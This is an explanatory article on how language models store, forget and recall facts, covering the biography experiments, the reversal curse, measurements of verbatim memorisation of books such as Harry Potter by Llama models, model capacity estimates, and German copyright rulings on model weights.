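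Retraining gave stronger evidence. Kandpal and colleagues chose questions with different numbers of relevant documents, deleted all of those documents, and retrained a 4.8-billion-weight model from scratch. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had had many documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the original model was already bad at them. *Rewriting History* (2025), which also experimented with adding and removing documents, reports that more documents made a model more likely to learn a fact but did not guarantee it, and that removing them did not always prevent the model from learning it.

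Chang and colleagues' results suggest a reason for this pattern. Common facts recur before the gain from the last mention has faded, while rare ones do not. Kandpal and colleagues' data cannot show whether there is a real threshold, though. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of documents, which would happen if facts had many different thresholds, but also if there were no threshold and every mention helped a little. A model may also answer some questions wrongly because it fails to recall facts it has encoded, and a trivia score cannot distinguish these from facts it never learned.

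If the threshold is real, training for longer on the same mixture of text would not help the model learn the rarest facts, because the interval between mentions would stay the same. Chang and colleagues hope that rare facts will appear more evenly in larger and more diverse corpora, but a comparison of five training corpora by Kandpal and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. Facts that were rare in one corpus were usually rare in the others, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

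Larger models do better on rare facts, but accuracy improves slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend across BLOOM models of different sizes and estimated that good accuracy on rare facts might take around a quadrillion weights, some 600 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has. That estimate is uncertain because the largest BLOOM model has only 176 billion weights, and developers have since changed their training text considerably. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey published four years after the estimate, describes persistent failures on rarely mentioned knowledge despite the growth of the models.

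### When the loss falls and recall does too

Developers often update a finished model by continuing its next-token training on new documents, a process called continued pretraining. They usually judge progress by the loss. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) tested whether a lower loss meant a model had learned the facts in the documents.

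The researchers collected 9,171 Wikipedia pages on 100 people and places, in January 2025 versions that contained facts newer than the models' original training text. After each pass through the pages, they asked the models ten questions about each person or place. The score was the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's reply.

In the longest run, a Llama model with 1 billion weights made 100 passes through the 100 main pages. The loss dropped quickly and then levelled off. The model's recall score on questions about the pages was 30 per cent before training, peaked at 37 to 38 per cent after three to five passes, and then fell to between 20 and 23 per cent.

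Results varied more in the shorter runs, which made ten passes through the full set of pages. An OLMo model rose from 41 per cent to 45 after two passes, then fell to 35 after ten, even though its loss fell throughout. The small Llama model rose from 30 to 40 per cent and stayed there, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ended almost where it had begun. The loss can keep falling without the model getting better at answering questions, because few of the tokens on a page are answers to questions people ask.

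These results do not show that training had erased the facts. In the ten-pass run, the small Llama model's score on a test of social common sense also fell, from 59 to 27 per cent. The test has three options per question, so guessing would give about 33 per cent. The lower score suggests that the model had partly stopped answering in the required format, which could also have lowered its recall scores.

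Mousavi and colleagues also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Removing the added weights would therefore have restored whatever the model knew beforehand. The new facts existed only in the added weights, and the experiment did not test whether they were still there after recall fell.

### Facts that come back

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, designed an experiment to tell hidden facts from erased ones. They trained a small network on the biographies of two groups of 2,000 invented people until it knew everyone's home town, employer and other attributes. For each attribute, the first group's answers all came from one half of the possible answers, and the second group's came from the other half. They then fine-tuned the network on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's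 half.

Recall of the first group's facts collapsed almost at once. It partly recovered as the network learned about the new people, even though the first group never appeared in training again. It then declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without the collapse and recovery.

The collapse happened because the network first learned from the new people that answers came from the second half of the cities. Suppose that, for a woman in the first group, the network gives her real home town, Boston, a score of 6. It gives Leeds, another first-half city, 4, and Denver, from the second half, 3. If fine-tuning adds 4 to every second-half city, Denver gets the highest score, 7. Boston still scores higher than Leeds, so the network has kept its information about this woman in particular, and subtracting the 4 would restore the right answer. When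 Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the real network's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

The recovery involves normalisation, a step that rescales the network's internal state to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, a large shift shared by everyone leaves less room for what is specific to each person. That does no harm while the network is only learning which half to choose from, but it interferes once the network has to learn which city belongs to whom. Training then shrinks the shift, and the old facts become readable again. Smaller changes specific to each old fact keep building up and cause the lasting loss.

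Palit and colleagues also tested a pretrained model, OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights, on 422 real facts that it had recalled correctly. Fine-tuning on invented people produced the same collapse, recovery and slow decline. Fine-tuning on real products and their manufacturers caused a loss of old facts that never reversed by itself, probably because a product gives some indication of the kind of company that makes it, so the shared shift stayed useful. Most of the old facts still came back when they removed the strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

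This is good evidence that a model that fails to answer correctly has not necessarily lost the fact, although it comes from one pretrained model and from new facts chosen so that their answers would not overlap with the old ones. The fading in Chang and colleagues' experiment may have been different. Their models kept training on ordinary, varied text, which is more like the case in which the new answers came from both halves, where Palit and colleagues found gradual forgetting and no recovery. A gain that fades during pretraining is therefore more likely to be gradually forgotten, though Chang and colleagues measured only the models' outputs and could not rule out that some trace of it remained in the model.

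Developers can reduce forgetting by continuing to train the model on some of the old text. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified one-layer model mathematically and concludes that penalising a model for moving away from its old weights changes only how fast it forgets, whereas mixing in even a little old text changes the final state that training reaches. Experiments on larger models supported this. Chang and colleagues' threshold would also suggest that replaying old text helps, since it shortens the interval between mentions of a fact.

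The form of the training text also matters. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a 4-billion-weight Qwen model learned 20 invented facts one after another and was then asked about the first 19. It answered 2.9 per cent of the questions correctly when its training had repeated a single statement of each fact, and 36.8 per cent when its training had used varied examples. Variety helps partly because a model can store a sentence without being able to answer a question about it, as earlier experiments with invented biographies showed.

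## Invented biographies, and the difference between storing a fact and using it

In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then asked them questions about those people. A program gave each person a unique name and picked a birth date, home town, university, subject of study and employer at random. The employer determined the sixth fact, the city where the person worked. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at MIT, and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

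Each biography had six sentences, one per fact, and the program built each sentence from one of about 50 templates. The main model had 124 million weights and went through the biographies 540 times. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as which university Forger attended, and tested it with the same questions about the other half. The people were invented, and no question about the second half had appeared in training, so the model could learn those answers only from the biographies.

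### One wording or several

When each person had a single biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model predicted the first token of each fact with more than 99 per cent accuracy. After full fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it answered nearly all of those questions correctly, but only 9.7 per cent of the questions about the other half.

Even that figure overstates how well the model did. The model got 33 per cent of the birth dates right, which contributes 5.5 points to the six-question average. Always answering "New York" for the work city would be right 13.7 per cent of the time. A model with 682 million weights also failed, after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

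Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the untrained half |
|---|---|
| One, facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five, with different wordings but a fixed order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wordings and orders | 96.6% |

Training was equally long in every case, so a model with five biographies per person processed each one about 108 times instead of 540. It still processed a biography of each person about 540 times in total, so the improvement came from variety.

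### What the model attaches a fact to

The training loss does little to make a model link Forger's employer to her name. By the time the model has to predict "Meta Platforms", its context also contains her birth date, home town, university and subject, and it can use any of these as a clue. The 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 home towns make more than 13 million combinations, so a date and a town are enough to identify almost anyone among 100,000 people. A model that had learned "whoever was born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton works for Meta" could have as low a loss as one that had learned "Forger works for Meta". But a question about Forger's employer gives only her name, so the first model could not answer it.

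If a person has several biographies with the facts in different orders, the employer sometimes comes right after the name. The name is then the only clue to the employer, so weights that connect the two reduce the loss. Shuffling a person's only biography does not have this effect, because the facts still appear in just one order. It may have made recall worse because the birth date no longer always came right after the name.

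Allen-Zhu and Li found evidence for this account in the models' internal states. Before fine-tuning the models on questions, they fed in biographies and trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from a model's state at different points in the text. For the model trained on one biography per person, a classifier predicted the employer correctly only about 2 per cent of the time at earlier points, but about 100 per cent of the time just before the employer's name. For the model trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could predict nearly all six facts before any of them appeared.

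In a second test, the classifiers received only the person's name, and their accuracy closely tracked how well each model later answered questions. Fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to have erased the facts, because the problem existed before fine-tuning. A more complex classifier might have detected a connection between the name and the facts that these missed.

Two other changes made the facts easier to recall. One was to mix questions about half of the people into the training text from the start, which raised accuracy on questions about the other half to 86.6 per cent, even when each person had only one biography. The model learned in an unusual order, first picking up answers from the questions and then becoming better at predicting the same people's biographies. It learned the biographies of the other half and began to answer questions about them only later. Allen-Zhu and Li compare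 this to a student who studies past exam papers to pass a test.

In the other change, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 more people, whom they call celebrities, with five varied biographies each. The original people still had one biography each, and the fine-tuning questions were all about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. Adding general text instead of celebrities did not bring this improvement, so the model seems to have learned from the celebrities' biographies how to store facts from that kind of text.

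### Answering a question about a stored fact

In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether models could use facts they could recall. They started with models trained on five varied biographies per person. These models could give almost everyone's birth date and 98 per cent of people's fields of study. They then fine-tuned the models on new kinds of question about some of the people and tested them with questions about other people.

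A model could also have trouble recalling just part of a fact. A model that correctly gave Forger's birth date as "October 2, 1996" might fail when asked only for the year. In the biographies, the year always came after the month and day, so the model had learned to predict it after seeing them. A model that had always read the employer before the work city could give them in that order but did much worse when asked for the city first.

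Other questions required the model to use the fact, such as by saying whether a person was born in an even month or comparing two people's birth months. To allow comparisons between subjects of study, Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of 100 subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score. Communications scored 28 and music 99, so a communications student was 71 points less lucky than a music student.

The models answered in two ways. They either gave the answer at once or first wrote the relevant facts, such as "October; September", and then the answer. The table gives their accuracy after fine-tuning on questions about 10,000 or 50,000 people:

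| Question | Guessing | At once, 10,000 people | At once, 50,000 people | Facts written first, 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was she born in an even month? | 50.0% | 75.9% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was her birth month later than his? | 54.2% | 65.4% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Was her subject luckier than his? | 50.5% | 52.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how many points? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The first row is the most surprising, because there are only 12 months to sort into even and odd, and the model could already recall everyone's birth month. Yet 10,000 examples took it only halfway from guessing to a perfect score. Letting it write the month first raised its score to 94.2 per cent with the same number of people. It wrote the right month 91.0 per cent of the time. If it had classified all of those correctly and guessed the rest, it would have scored 95.5 per cent, so nearly all its remaining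 errors came from recalling the wrong month.

Writing the month helps because it moves the fact from the weights into the context, where models are much better at using it. GPT-4, for example, could tell whether two small numbers in a question had an even sum without writing out the sum. Models struggled to recall a fact and use it in a single step, and training them on written steps did little to fix this. Models that had seen such steps in half of their training examples scored 80.3 per cent on even months when they had to answer immediately.

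The results were somewhat better with more data. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a larger model on biographies of five million people and on comparison questions covering 2.5 million people. In their table, it ranked subjects correctly about 70 to 73 per cent of the time, against 50.5 per cent for guessing, although they describe this as barely better than random. When it answered immediately, it still got only 1 to 4 per cent of the point differences right.

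They also tested GPT-4 in 2023 on real people whose birth dates it could give. When asked which of two people born between 1900 and 1910 was older, without first writing out their birth dates, it was right 52.3 per cent of the time, slightly better than guessing. For people born between 1900 and 1950, it was right 71.1 per cent of the time. Newer models can get round this problem by thinking before they answer, as long as their thinking includes the relevant facts.

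### Joining two stored facts

Some questions require two stored facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and two other models on facts about invented couples. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then tested whether a model could say where Russ's spouse was born.

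The training set contained 693 such pairs of facts, with 30 paraphrases of every question and answer. For 450 pairs, it also included the combined question, with and without the intermediate step, so the models could learn the task. The test used the combined questions for the other 243 pairs.

The models had learned the individual facts and did well on the combined questions when they could write the spouse's name first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The two models whose loss Balesni and colleagues could measure gave the right city about the same probability as a city picked at random from the other answers.

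One possible reason is the order in which a model does its calculations. Text passes through a stack of layers, and a later layer can use an earlier layer's results, but not the reverse. A model would therefore have to find Hay in an early layer to look up her birthplace in a later one. But if fine-tuning had spread the facts evenly over the layers, they would have been in a usable order about half the time, and the models would have got about half the answers right. Balesni and colleagues also tried forcing the order by training lower layers on the marriages and higher layers on the birthplaces, but that didn't work either.

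The models could, however, answer at once if the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. They could also often do so if only one fact was invented and the other came from pretraining. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language was Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language without first writing "Python".

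This matters for the even-month results because Allen-Zhu and Li's models had read only biographies, so they had to learn which months were even from the fine-tuning questions. A web-trained model already has that fact from pretraining and might need much less practice. Balesni and colleagues warn that an artificial experiment can make a model look less capable than it is, and that a test on real facts can make it look more capable than it is if the training text happened to contain the combined answer.

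### Searching backwards

Every ordinary biography in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments began with the person's name. In Part 3.2, they asked the models for the first name of the person with a given birth date, home town, university, subject, employer and work city. Accuracy was close to zero, even with five varied biographies per person, and even when the models had trained from the start on such questions about half of the people. It improved only when the name came later in the biographies, after some of the facts.

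Written steps helped with the even-month question, but they do little to help a model find a name unless it can get there by recalling text in the order it learned it. GPT-4 could do this with the Bible, where verse numbers can come before or after the verse. Asked for the verse before a given one, it could write the number of the given verse, subtract one, and recall the verse with the new number. The sentences in *Pride and Prejudice* aren't numbered, and given one of them, GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9 per cent of the time and the previous one 0.8 per cent of the time.

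Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the same failure at about the same time and named it in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all with the name and the description in the same order.

When the name came first in training, GPT-3 gave the right description for 50.0 per cent of the names but never the right name for a description. When the description came first, it gave the right name for 96.7 per cent of the descriptions and the right description for 0.1 per cent of the names. Results did not improve when the training data included other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such statements are reversible.

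Berglund and colleagues also found that the right name was no more probable after its description than a random name from the training set. So the model had not learned a weak version of the reverse fact that a better question might have brought out. But models could easily reverse the original statement when it was in the context.

Berglund and colleagues' evidence from real facts was less direct. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given one of those parents, it could name the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time. It could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name her son. They suspected that the training text rarely put the parent first, but they had no access to the text to check.

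### Why the order matters

The next-token objective provides much of the explanation. Leaving out the small words, the loss on a sentence that puts a name before a description has two parts:

loss = −ln p(name) − ln p(description, given the name)

Training on the sentence makes the name more probable at the start of a text and the description more probable after the name. A reverse question depends on the probability of the name given the description. That probability is not in the formula because the model never has to predict the name with the description already in its context.

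In probability theory, the two directions are connected:

p(name, given the description) = p(name) × p(description, given the name) / p(description)

Someone who knew the three probabilities on the right could calculate the one on the left. A language model does not do this calculation, and ordinary training does not check whether its answers in the two directions agree.

Although both directions use the same weights, training on one does not seem to improve the other. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by Zhu and colleagues (2024) that it does not in a simplified one-layer model. In that model, one weight connects A to B and another connects B to A, and training on "A is B" strengthens only the first. Large models are more complicated, but Berglund and colleagues' measurements suggest that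 the same is true of them.

### Attempts to remove the reversal curse

A developer can add the missing order to the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every passage twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. Golovneva and colleagues argue that a larger corpus would not be enough, because many facts are so rare that they may appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens.

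Another approach is to change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learned by filling in blanks using the text on both sides, was more robust to the curse than ordinary models. A related fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy on a reversal test by about 70 percentage points.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry looked inside models that had improved in this way. They trained Gemma-3 4B, an ordinary next-token model, on sentences with some words blanked out, each followed by the complete sentence. They also trained BERT, an older model designed to fill in blanks. On reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, Gemma reached 45.0 per cent and BERT 86.4 per cent, whereas ordinary training left accuracy near zero. Accuracy fell to zero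 for both models if the blanks never covered the celebrity's name, so the method worked only when the model sometimes had to work out the name from the description.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared a model's internal states when it was about to give the description and when it was about to give the name. The two states were far apart. If the model had a single record of the fact and could use it in both directions, they should have been more alike than the states for unrelated facts. The researchers also looked for a consistent change that turned the state for a fact into the state for its reverse, but a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish that change from a change to some other fact.

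They conclude that the models stored the two directions as separate entries. A model can therefore pass a reversal test by learning two associations without connecting them as one fact. The evidence is limited because the comparison of states covered only 20 facts, and the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated connection may exist.

Jeon and colleagues studied masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks and suffer much less from the reversal curse. They point out that blanks alone do not explain this. Filling the blank in "___ is B" teaches a model to put A before B, whereas the reverse question, "B is ___", asks it to put A after B. In their one-layer analysis, B adds the following amount to the score for A:

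contribution = α × Y

Y measures how strongly B suggests A, regardless of the two words' positions. The attention weight α determines how much the word at B's position affects the prediction. Training with A before B increases Y, and the model can use the same Y when A comes after B. The model still has separate entries for the two directions, one for how strongly B suggests A and another for how strongly A suggests B.

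Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training text, but no reversed facts. A pretrained model with 1 billion weights then answered 50 per cent of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone.

Their explanation again uses a one-layer model. After training only on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob", the model gives every wife the same score when asked for Bob's wife. The identity statements add a connection from each name to itself. Gradient descent tends towards the simplest weights that fit all the training statements, and with those weights "Bob" also somewhat raises the score of "Alice". The proof assumes, among other things, that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband",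 which is at best roughly true of a real model.

Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that models of this kind cannot search backwards at all unless the reverse order is in the training text. Ma and colleagues' result is evidence that this conclusion is too strong, although their model still failed on half of the questions. One of their suggested statements, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", also comes close to teaching the rule for reversing a marriage.

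### From uniform biographies to natural text

Allen-Zhu and Li controlled everything their models read, so the rise from 9.7 to 96.6 per cent is strong evidence that varied text can make a fact recallable. Their experiments also prove that a model can predict a text almost perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it. They don't establish how many facts a web-trained model can reproduce but not use in answers, because natural text differs from the biographies in some ways that would raise that number and others that would lower it.

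Natural text is more varied, with a well-known fact appearing on many pages in different words and orders. The celebrity experiment suggests that this variety also helps with people who appear on only one page. The benefit does not depend on templates, since adding celebrities raised accuracy on the other people from 10.0 to 76.3 per cent when a Llama model wrote the biographies in a more natural style.

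Real facts are also related to each other, and this could make them harder to recall. In the template biographies, a person's employer was unrelated to their subject or home town. The only related pair was the employer and the work city, and the work city was the fact the models recalled least well. They had attached it to the employer instead of the person. A real biography has many such connections, so a model has more chances to attach a fact to something other than the name.

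Repetition is probably the largest difference between these experiments and training on web text. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models on text about each person hundreds of times, with no other text in between. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, such intervening text made facts fade. A web-trained model may see an obscure page only once and never encode its facts, and then better wording could not help retrieve them. The effects of later fine-tuning seem to carry over better, since the collapse and partial recovery that Palit and colleagues found in their small biography network also occurred in a pretrained model.

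The biographies are also short, at about 73 tokens each. A model that can recite a biography after 540 readings has memorised a few sentences, whereas a novel can run to more than 100,000 tokens.

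## Whole books held word for word

Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2024, can write out almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given its first few words. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports this result, along with measurements of how much of 200 books each of 14 downloadable models had memorised. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used in training its Llama models. Most of the models could reproduce almost nothing from most of the books.

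### Measuring one passage at a time

Cooper and colleagues took overlapping passages of 100 tokens from each book, starting a new one every 10 characters. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so it gave about 27,000 passages. The model receives the first 50 tokens of a passage as its context. The measure is the probability that it would then write the next 50 tokens exactly, which is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

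p(continuation) = p(token 51) × p(token 52) × … × p(token 100)

Each probability on the right depends on all the real tokens before it in the passage. The researchers run the real passage through the model once, without generating any text, and read off the probability it gives each token, much as a training program does when it computes the loss.

The probability that the model writes the whole 50-token continuation is the product of 50 token probabilities, so it is tiny unless nearly all of them are close to 1. For an even chance of success, the tokens need an average probability of 0.5^(1/50), or about 0.986. At an average of 0.9, the model succeeds only about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Token probabilities in ordinary text are much lower. At a loss of 1.7 per token, roughly where the Instella model finished its pretraining, the probability of getting 50 tokens right is about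 1 in 10³⁷.

Cooper and colleagues counted a continuation as memorised if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average probability of about 0.871 per token. To check that a model could not reach this threshold by guessing well, they tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models were trained. One was the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, from which they took about 62,000 passages. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every continuation was more than a trillion times less probable than the threshold. General knowledge of English and of how novels are written is therefore not enough to produce a false positive.

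A book's score is its coverage, the share of its characters that fall within at least one memorised continuation. The tester supplies the real text before each continuation, so a coverage of 90 per cent does not mean the model could write 90 per cent of the book in one go.

### From *Harry Potter* to *Sandman Slim*

The table shows the coverage of eight books for three Llama models and for Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

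| Book | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 2.62% | 34.83% | 96.27% | 58.21% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 12.51% | 73.60% | 88.77% | 26.86% |
| *1984* | 16.21% | 67.27% | 81.19% | 30.59% |
| *Ulysses* | 0.61% | 1.55% | 76.11% | 0.88% |
| *The Alchemist* | 2.92% | 11.90% | 49.06% | 5.84% |
| *Beloved* | 0.45% | 1.87% | 12.54% | 1.55% |
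| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 0.13% | 1.39% | 2.71% | 0.16% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.29% | 0.32% | 0.43% | 0.38% |

The typical book is much more like *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, than like *Harry Potter*. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised more than any other model, most of the 200 books had a coverage below 2 per cent, and some of that memorised text is only the copyright notice. Famous books are also overrepresented among the 200, because Cooper and colleagues drew only half of them at random and chose the other half to include popular books, obscure ones, and books by authors who were suing Meta. When they instead took random passages from all of Books3, they found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent. Even with an average that low, a model can contain a complete copy of a particular novel.

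The figure of 81.19 per cent for *1984* is probably too low for the novel itself, because the file also contained an editor's foreword and an appendix that the model had not memorised. The figure for *Harry Potter* depends heavily on how likely the model must be to write the next 50 tokens correctly for a passage to count. Coverage falls from 96.27 per cent to 90.89 per cent if that probability must be at least 1 per cent, to 75.44 per cent if it must be at least 10 per cent, and to 43.26 per cent if it must be at least 50 per cent.

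Prompting a model with a longer passage from a book can bring out more of the book's text. With 800 tokens of context instead of 50, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. A low score in the table is therefore weak evidence that the text is missing from the weights. But long stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* stayed below the threshold at every context length the researchers tried.

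Because of the effect of context, Cooper and colleagues thought a model might recite a well-memorised book by itself, since each correct page would help it with the next. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it write 50 tokens at a time. At each step, their program kept the eight most probable continuations so far instead of drawing tokens at random. Once the context reached 3,000 tokens, the program dropped the oldest text as new text arrived, so the model was soon working entirely from its own output. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, and the program then added the next chapter heading.

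The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book. The two texts had a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting, although the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. Cooper and colleagues describe this as an extreme case, unlike most of the books they tested. In January 2026, a group that included some of the same researchers reported extracting long passages of some books from commercial models too.

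### How much a model can hold

A model cannot memorise everything in its training text, because its weights can store only a limited amount of information. Researchers have estimated this capacity in two main ways, which measure different things.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random data. Random data contain no grammar or other patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Suppose the data are a million coin tosses, which take a million bits to record. If the trained model gives the right result a probability of 0.9 every time, someone who had the model would need only −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, to record each toss. The model has therefore stored the other 0.85 million bits or so. When the researchers used more random data, the models stored more bits, up to a limit of about 3.6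 bits per weight.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured factual knowledge instead. Using invented facts, they estimated that models store about 2 bits per weight, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). Their biographies had 67,200 possible birth dates, so specifying one takes about 16 bits, and a model would need about eight weights to store each person's date. This estimate covers the facts but not their wording, which a model would also need to store to reproduce a novel. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites a calculation by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion weights, and 100 passes through the data, to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database.

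Neither figure applies to every model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes an experiment that followed Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels and a different family of models. The experiment gave only about 0.8 bits per weight. The largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion weights, so applying their figure to Llama 3.1 70B means extrapolating well beyond the sizes they tested.

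With that caution, 70 billion weights at 3.6 bits each would hold 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes of text, about 1,900 times the model's capacity.

This comparison exaggerates the shortage, because a model that knows English does not have to store every letter. It needs to store only what it could not have predicted, which is what the loss measures. A loss of 1.7 is equivalent to about 2.45 bits per token, or 4.6 terabytes for 15 trillion tokens. That is still almost 150 times what the model could hold, even if it used none of its weights for grammar, arithmetic or anything else, so it has to memorise selectively.

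A single book takes up very little of this capacity. By the same calculation, the roughly 68,000 tokens of *The Great Gatsby* would need about 21 kilobytes, and 200,000 books of that length would need about 4 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 70B could in principle have memorised a collection the size of Books3 if it had learned little else. Limited capacity explains why the model cannot memorise everything, but there must be another reason it memorised *Ulysses* and not *Sandman Slim*.

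### Which passages a model keeps

Repetition is the best-supported explanation for why models memorise some books word for word. If a sentence occurs once in the training text, memorising it reduces the loss in only one place. If it occurs on 10,000 web pages, memorising it reduces the loss in 10,000 places, and each new copy strengthens the memory before it fades, as happened with the repeated passages in the OLMo experiment. Training therefore tends to use the available capacity on text that people copy and quote.

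A model that can continue a passage from a book may never have trained on the book, because the passage may also be quoted elsewhere. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested, from Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had all memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*. Both parts contain famous lines, and the researchers confirmed that many websites reproduce them. Phi 4 is an even clearer case, because Microsoft did not train it on whole copyrighted books. It could still continue passages in four small areas of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These contained well-known quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention.

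Books that are out of copyright, and so free to copy, also score highly. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was 90.83 per cent for John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, 84.20 for *Pride and Prejudice* and 83.52 for *Frankenstein*. Popularity does not have the same effect. The model had memorised less than 3 per cent of *Fifty Shades of Grey*, one of the best-selling novels of its decade. This is probably because selling a copy adds nothing to the training text, whereas quoting a passage on a study site or in an online essay does.

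Models of similar size can differ greatly on the same book, so copies on the web are not the whole explanation. Meta trained both Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B on Books3, but coverage of *Ulysses* was 1.55 per cent for the older model and 76.11 per cent for the newer one. Newer Llama models generally memorised more from particular books than older ones of the same size class. The newer models trained on far more text, which may have included more copies of *Ulysses*, and Meta may have repeated some of its sources. The coverage figures cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Cooper and colleagues stress that a developer's choices, including whether to remove duplicates from the training text, make a large difference.

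A model's size also affects how much of a book it memorizes. Llama 3.1 8B belongs to the same generation as the 70-billion-weight model but covered only 2.62 per cent of *Harry Potter*. On Morris and colleagues' estimate, it would have room for 3.6 gigabytes, compared with 31.5 for the larger model, so a passage would need to be repeated more often to be memorized.

### Whether weights contain a copy

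Two courts gave different answers to this question in November 2025. In Munich, GEMA, which manages copyright for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which OpenAI agreed it had used to train GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the court found that simple questions, such as asking for a song's lyrics, could make ChatGPT reproduce large parts of them almost exactly. It ruled on 11 November that the weights contained a reproduction, even if the lyrics existed there only as numerical probabilities. OpenAI has appealed. It argues that the models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies that anyone can simply call up, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). The Munich court took the same view of Suno, a music generator, in July 2026.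 The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also lose some detail of the original. Suno has said that it will appeal.

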